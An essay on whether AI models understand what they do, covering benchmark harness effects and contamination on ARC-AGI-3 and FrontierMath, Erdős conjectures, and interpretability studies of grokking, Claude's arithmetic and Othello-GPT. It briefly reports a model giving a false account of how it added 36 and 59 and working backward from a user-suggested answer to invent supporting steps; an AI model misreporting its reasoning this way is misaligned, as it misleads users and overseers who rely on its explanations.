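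OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the test set-up, or harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses long records so that they fit. A widely reported comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but the scores came from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

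The set-up can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, but a model that can't keep its earlier reasoning will plausibly lose track of what it has worked out. Burnell and colleagues worry that if we count everything a harness adds as part of the model's intelligence, we might as well say that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. But keeping your own train of thought from one move to the next, as every human player could, isn't much like having a calculator.

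About 500 members of the public played the games. For each level, ARC Prize took the median number of moves among the people who completed it. With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer moves than this median on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. Its notes described the objects, the rules and the next steps of a plan in a compact shorthand it made up as it played.

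This is good evidence of functional understanding, at least of small games with fixed rules. Astra had to find out how unfamiliar games worked and use what it learned, and it did so with less trial and error than most people. It may have had more practice than they did, because some of the games are public and OpenAI could have trained it on similar ones. Under Chollet's formula, such practice would lower its score for the same level of skill. ARC Prize does not call Astra a general intelligence, because the games are much more predictable than the real world.

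### Problems nobody had solved

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, which doesn't publish the solutions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98%. Unpublished solutions rule out memorised answers only if the company that trained the model hasn't seen them. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions in an earlier round of testing. Epoch held back the other 20.

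Having access to the solutions does not mean that OpenAI trained on them, and it already had this access when its GPT-5 Pro solved only six of the 48. Epoch has since revised the set, but if the held-back problems are still in it, a score of 98% means that Astra solved nearly all of those too. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain most of the score, but memorised methods might, since mathematicians already know how to solve these problems.

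Open problems are a stricter test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests whether models can prove or disprove 68 conjectures that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular, all still open in August 2026. Models had to write their proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step, and had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Astra resolved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable resolved none. Astra resolved another three in further attempts, many with larger budgets.

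One of those three is a problem that Erdős worked on in 1931, when he was 18. Take the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7. No two different selections from them add up to the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 also have this property, but their largest member is 8. Erdős wanted to know how small the largest member can be. In a set of n numbers made by doubling from 1, the largest is half of 2ⁿ. For large sets, mathematicians had got it down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ, and Erdős conjectured that it could never go below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture, but its first disproof cost $405, so it didn't count towards the two.

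By the end of October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it isn't a score for any one model.

A model can't recall a solution that doesn't exist, but a problem may be listed as open only because nobody has noticed the solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found solutions in published papers that Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list, hadn't known about (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This is less likely to have happened with the 68, because Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty, and mathematicians have studied most of them closely for decades. Astra resolved one of the conjectures in all six of its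 attempts, and on a first look Adamczewski and Bloom count three different arguments among the six, so it doesn't seem to have been reproducing one stored proof.

They are more cautious about whether the ideas are new. Astra could consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, as in an open-book exam. New proofs often combine known techniques, and even a famous problem may need only a small change to an old method. Solving an open problem therefore doesn't show that a system did more than recombine known methods.

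But recombining methods is very different from what the rote student does. She has one method and can't say when it applies. Someone who can pick the relevant methods from thousands and combine them so that every step follows is applying, adapting and connecting what they know, and functional understanding consists largely of those abilities.

Something must have guided Astra's search, because there are far too many possible proofs for blind changes to hit on a valid one. Trial and error may still have contributed a lot, since Astra could keep checking its attempts in Lean, as Benny checked his answers against the key. But Benny only had to change his answer to match the one in the key, whereas Lean can show that a step fails but has no finished proof to copy.

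Astra solved only two of the 68 problems, but nobody else had solved any of them at that point, so the low mark is very little evidence about whether it learned by rote. The test also doesn't assess how well Astra can explain its solutions. A Lean proof contains every step, but when Bloom was trying to understand the disproof of the 1931 conjecture, he recast it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. A mathematician who had discovered the disproof would expect to be asked why it works and what else it might be good for, and a Lean proof doesn't show how well Astra would answer those questions.

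## What have trained networks learned: answers, methods or models of the subject?

Researchers can look inside a neural network to study how it gets its answers, which an examiner can't do with the Euclid pupil. They can read every number in it, change some, and run it again. If Block is right that intelligence depends on the process behind the answers, the network's inner workings are the obvious thing to examine.

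It is difficult to tell which of these a network has learned because nobody wrote its process down. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* explains that models such as Claude learn their own strategies during training, and that their developers don't understand how they do most of what they do. Interpretability researchers try to work out these strategies from the numbers inside a network. They look for a pattern in the numbers, suggest what it does, and alter it to see whether the answers change as predicted.

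### From stored answers to a method

The clearest case involves a very small network and modular arithmetic, in which the numbers go round in a circle. Modulo 5, the numbers run from 0 to 4 and then start again at 0. Counting four steps on from 3 gives 4, 0, 1, 2, so 3 + 4 = 2.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on part of a table of such problems and tested them on the rest. In their best-known example, a network trained on half of the divisions modulo 97 got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps, but took almost a million steps to do as well on the other half. For most of that time it was like a pupil who has memorised the answers. The researchers called the late improvement "grokking", after Robert Heinlein's word for an alien kind of deep understanding. When the problem was to calculate x³ + xy² + y, however, the networks only memorised,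 even after seeing 95% of the table.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network had learned. The network added numbers modulo 113 and was trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums. Its method is easier to follow modulo 5.

Put the numbers 0 to 4 round a circle, 72° apart, with 0 at 0°. Then 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. Together they make 504°, which is a full turn plus 144°, and 144° is where 2 is. The network stores each number as a cosine and a sine, which are the coordinates of its point on the circle:

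3: cos 216° = −0.81, sin 216° = −0.59

4: cos 288° = 0.31, sin 288° = −0.95

It combines them using two rules from school trigonometry:

cos 504° = (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81

sin 504° = (−0.59 × 0.31) + (−0.81 × −0.95) = 0.59

These are the coordinates of the point at 144°. The network then compares this point with each possible answer, c, by calculating cos(2π(3 + 4 − c)/5), where 2π is a full turn.

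| Possible answer, c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The highest score goes to 2, so the network answers 2.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are only about 3° apart, so an answer that was one too high would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network widens this gap by using five circles at once. Going up by one moves you 14/113 of the way round the first circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of the way round the others. The right answer still scores 1 on every circle, but an answer that is one too high scores 0.71 on the first and less than zero on the other four. If all five counted equally, its total would be about −2, compared with 5 for the right answer.

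Nanda and colleagues had several reasons for thinking that the network does this. Its stored numbers rise and fall in regular waves, and nearly all of the pattern comes from five frequencies. Of the 512 units in its main layer, 433 closely follow a formula that uses just one of these frequencies. Because a pattern can be present without affecting the network's answers, the researchers also removed parts of its calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies sharply increased the network's error, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. This is strong evidence that the network gets its answers from the circles.

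They also used the five frequencies to track the change during training. For the first 1,400 passes through the examples, the network memorised the sums and did not use the circles. Over the next 8,000 passes it came to rely on the circles even for sums it had already memorised, while its results on new sums hardly changed. It lost the memorised answers only after that, and its score on new sums rose sharply. Someone who saw only the scores would have thought that the network learned nothing for 8,000 passes and then learned everything at once.

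The network switched from memorised answers to the circles because the training procedure constantly shrinks the numbers in the network, which favours solutions that work with small numbers. The circles work with smaller numbers than the memorised answers do. Without this shrinking, or something similar, the network went on memorising.

So the network began with something like a lookup table and ended with a method. It still has very little functional understanding, and it can do less than the Euclid pupil. It can answer 12,769 questions, all of one kind, but it can't explain an answer or use its method to work out what time a train arrives.

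But nobody taught the network its method. Training produced it by making small corrections after errors. The modest claim is that some problems can be solved without understanding them. This case extends that claim from following a method to finding one, but not very far, because people chose the problem, supplied the right answers, and designed the training. Finding the proof of a difficult theorem may be quite different.

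Later studies have found the circles in other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometry in an image-generating model that adds numbers shown as pictures. But we can't infer a network's method from its correct answers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can lead networks to learn quite different mechanisms for the same sums.

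### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Language models are much larger than these networks, and their arithmetic is less tidy. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

The model seems to have memorised the last-digit step, as many people have memorised the sums of single digits. The estimate is less like anything taught in school. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its explanation was that it had added the ones, carried the 1, and added the tens.

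This answer is false as a report of what the model did, but it is a good explanation of why 36 + 59 is 95. An adult who is quick at mental arithmetic might add 60 to 36, take away 1, and then explain the sum to a child by carrying. We wouldn't conclude that she didn't understand addition. Functional understanding includes being able to explain what one knows, and a good explanation needn't describe how one got the answer. Still, training taught the model both to add and to explain addition, and it could have learned either without the other, so an examiner can infer less about its adding from a good explanation than he might expect.

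The same research contains better evidence of functional understanding. The part of the model that responds to a 6 and a 9 is also active in texts that don't look like sums. One was a table of astronomical measurements. Earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicted that one starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. In another text, the model had to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the part for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998.

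The journal question tests transfer, as the floor-tile question does. It contains no instruction to add, but the model used the same piece of arithmetic as it did for 36 + 59. The researchers don't know how it detected that addition was needed, which is unfortunate, because recognising when a method applies is what the rote student can't do.

Other calculations are less impressive. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* describes how, when a calculation is too hard for Claude and the user suggests an answer, Claude may start from that number and look for steps that lead to it. Benny did much the same with the answer key, and a teacher who read only the finished working might mark both correct.

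Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models do arithmetic by combining many partial rules. One unit might respond when the answer lies in a certain range, and another when it ends in a certain digit. For 47 + 25, one rule favouring numbers between 65 and 80 and another favouring numbers ending in 2 would together pick out 72. A collection of such rules is more than a lookup table, because it can give the answer to a sum the model has never seen. But it isn't quite a method, because a method gives the right answer to every question of its kind, and nothing guarantees that the rules will.

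In the same year, Laura Ruis and colleagues studied which training documents most influenced a model's answers. For factual questions, the influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematical problems, they usually showed how to solve that kind of problem, for example with a worked solution or code, without giving the answer. This suggests that the models had learned procedures from examples rather than memorised answers, but the rote student also learns her procedure from worked examples.

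### What Grzankowski looks for inside

In 2023, a group at Microsoft claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, largely because it did well on new and varied tasks. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, argues that this was the wrong way to look for intelligence. When a child passes a psychologist's test, we have good reason to think she did it the way an adult would, because her brain is like an adult's and has the same evolutionary history. We have no such reason with a language model. He compares the problem with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Investigators found that the horse was responding to people's unintended cues, so its success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer.

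Grzankowski's positive view comes from Dretske's theory of aboutness, which says that a state can come to represent something because a system has learned to use it as a sign of that thing. He thinks intelligence requires a system to do what it does partly because of what its states represent. He doesn't offer a complete definition, but he applies this standard to two networks.

GPT-2 Small can supply the name "Mary" when given an unfinished sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and John then gives some milk to someone. Researchers found that it does this by finding the names, ruling out any that occur twice, and outputting the one that is left. Grzankowski calls this a dumb process, because it makes no use of the fact that people don't usually give things to themselves. Suppose the sentence were "After John and Mary went to the shops, Mary asked for milk and John gave a bottle to".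 Both names now occur twice, so someone who had only this rule would have no name left to choose.

The other network, Othello-GPT, learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its training data were lists of moves, such as "E3", without the rules or any description of the board. Kenneth Li and colleagues found a pattern inside the network that corresponded to the state of each square. They then changed the pattern for one square in the middle of a calculation, as if a piece had been swapped, and the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Grzankowski thinks that, if these results hold up, this is a real spark of intelligence.

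This is evidence that the network has learned more than a method for getting answers, since it seems to keep track of the position and work from that. In *GPT's Very Inhuman Mind*, Cohn-Gordon gives a good reason why it might. A chess program may receive a position as a string of letters and numbers. If a programmer wants it to determine whether black can take a piece, she has to make it first work out from the string where the pieces are. The same reasoning applies to a network that has to learn the task for itself.

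Cohn-Gordon is more doubtful about looking inside a network for understanding. He draws on Ryle's story of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and departments and then asks where the university is. In Ryle's view, intelligence is no more a separate ingredient behind intelligent behaviour than the university is a separate building. This is a fair warning to anyone who expects to find a distinct part of the network that is its understanding. It has less force against Grzankowski, because he is comparing two ways of doing something rather than looking for an extra thing.

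His standard needs some care, though. At the lowest level, Othello-GPT multiplies and adds numbers just as GPT-2 Small does, so simple steps can't be what makes a process dumb. That depends on whether the network keeps track of the things its task is about. The result for GPT-2 Small also concerns only one kind of sentence in a very small model. It shows how the model filled this particular gap, and the model may do something more intelligent elsewhere.

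### Beckmann and Queloz's grades

Beckmann and Queloz think it is a mistake to ask whether language models as a class understand. A model has many mechanisms, some crude and some sophisticated, and it may use both kinds on the same question, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with 36 + 59. Beckmann and Queloz take understanding something to mean seeing how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three grades of understanding by what a model has connected.

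They call the lowest grade conceptual understanding. A model has it when one internal pattern, called a feature, responds to the same thing in many forms. Their main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. It responded most strongly only when that bridge was present, so it wasn't just a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

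The next grade is state-of-the-world understanding, in which the model connects features to represent facts. The bridge's feature might activate one for San Francisco, so the model can recall where the bridge is. The highest grade is principled understanding, which a model reaches when it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact mechanism that connects them. The paper treats grokking as an early sign that training can lead a network to do this.

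Researchers can use the grades to decide what to look for. A model with separate, unlinked features for the bridge in English and in French lacks a connection that a bilingual person would have. The grades also match several parts of functional understanding, which includes connecting what one knows. They don't concern strong understanding, because a feature can connect English with French whether or not the model experiences anything.

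However, the highest grade seems too easy to reach. Euclid's method is a compact procedure that connects infinitely many facts about common divisors. If having such a procedure were enough for principled understanding, a pupil who memorised the method would understand common divisors in this sense without knowing what a common divisor is. Beckmann and Queloz can reply that she has only the rule, and that understanding a principle means grasping why the facts hold. That is a good answer about the pupil, but it applies to the network too. Compactness is a good sign that a network has learned a method instead of memorising a list of answers, but it doesn't show that the network knows why the method works.

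### A method is still a method

A sceptic can accept all these findings and say that they describe more methods. Searle's man could carry out these methods by hand without knowing that he was adding or that there was a game called Othello. Interpretability explains how a network gets from one set of numbers to another, and Searle never denied that such an explanation exists.

This reply works well against any claim to have found strong understanding, since none of the experiments tests for experience. It is much weaker against claims of functional understanding. Someone who can use the connection between a journal's volume number and its year doesn't lack functional understanding just because she uses a method to do so. The rote student's trouble was that she had one method and didn't know when to use it. To judge whether a system has functional understanding, we need to know which methods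 it has, how it chooses between them, and what it can do when they fail. Researchers can answer these questions for a few small networks and a few tasks in larger ones.

The sceptic can also argue that a structure may match a subject without being about it. As Beckmann and Queloz put the objection, any system that predicts its data efficiently will have some inner states that vary with whatever produced the data, so we should expect a state that varies with mentions of the bridge, whether or not it is about the bridge. They reply, following other philosophers, that a representation must also help to cause the system's behaviour and explain why the system succeeds. The experiment with the amplified feature, like the one with the altered board in Othello-GPT, shows that these states affect what the network produces.

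This reply rules out idle correlations. It is less clear that it settles what a state is about, and the networks that add are a good place to see why. Power and colleagues gave their networks a separate symbol for each number, with no digits and no indication of which numbers were large. Take four symbols, A, B, C and D, and read them in either of these ways:

| Symbol | Read as a number to add, modulo 4 | Read as a number to multiply, modulo 5 |
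|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 3 |

If B and D are added, 1 + 3 is 4, which is 0 modulo 4, so the answer is A. If they are multiplied, 2 × 3 is 6, which is 1 modulo 5, so the answer is again A. Combining C with D gives B on both readings. The two readings agree for every pair, so a network trained on this table would learn exactly the same thing whether its designer had been adding or multiplying. Power and colleagues point out that, for every prime number, multiplying modulo the prime, leaving out 0, is the same task for the network as adding modulo one less than the prime.

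*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows what this looks like inside a network. Earlier researchers thought that networks trained on multiplication used a messier method than those trained on addition, because they looked for waves with the numbers in their ordinary order. In the table, the order A, B, C, D puts the products in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, which are the powers of 2 modulo 5, and multiplying powers means adding their exponents. When researchers analyse the network in terms of powers, the waves become simple again. The network multiplies by adding exponents, which wrap around like the hours on a clock.

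The network's workings fit equally well whether we read its state for B as being about 1 or about 2. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the adding network as representing numbers as rotations, which is the natural description if we know that the designer had addition in mind. The state's effects don't settle which reading is right, because they are the same on both. The training history doesn't settle it either, because the same answers received the same corrections on both readings.

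The best reply is that the state is about neither number. It may be about a place in the structure that the two tables share, in the way that something might count as 28 just by having the right relations to other numbers. Grzankowski similarly leaves open what Othello-GPT's states represent, and suggests that it might be the Othello board as an abstract object rather than any physical board. This position is reasonable for mathematics and board games. On this view, the network has states that are about something, though perhaps not what its designer had in mind.

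The same reply doesn't work for the Golden Gate Bridge, which is a particular object rather than a place in a structure. If Claude's feature is about that bridge, this is probably because people photographed and wrote about it, and the model learned from what they produced. Because those events took place outside the model, researchers who knew every number inside it would still have to investigate where its training data came from.
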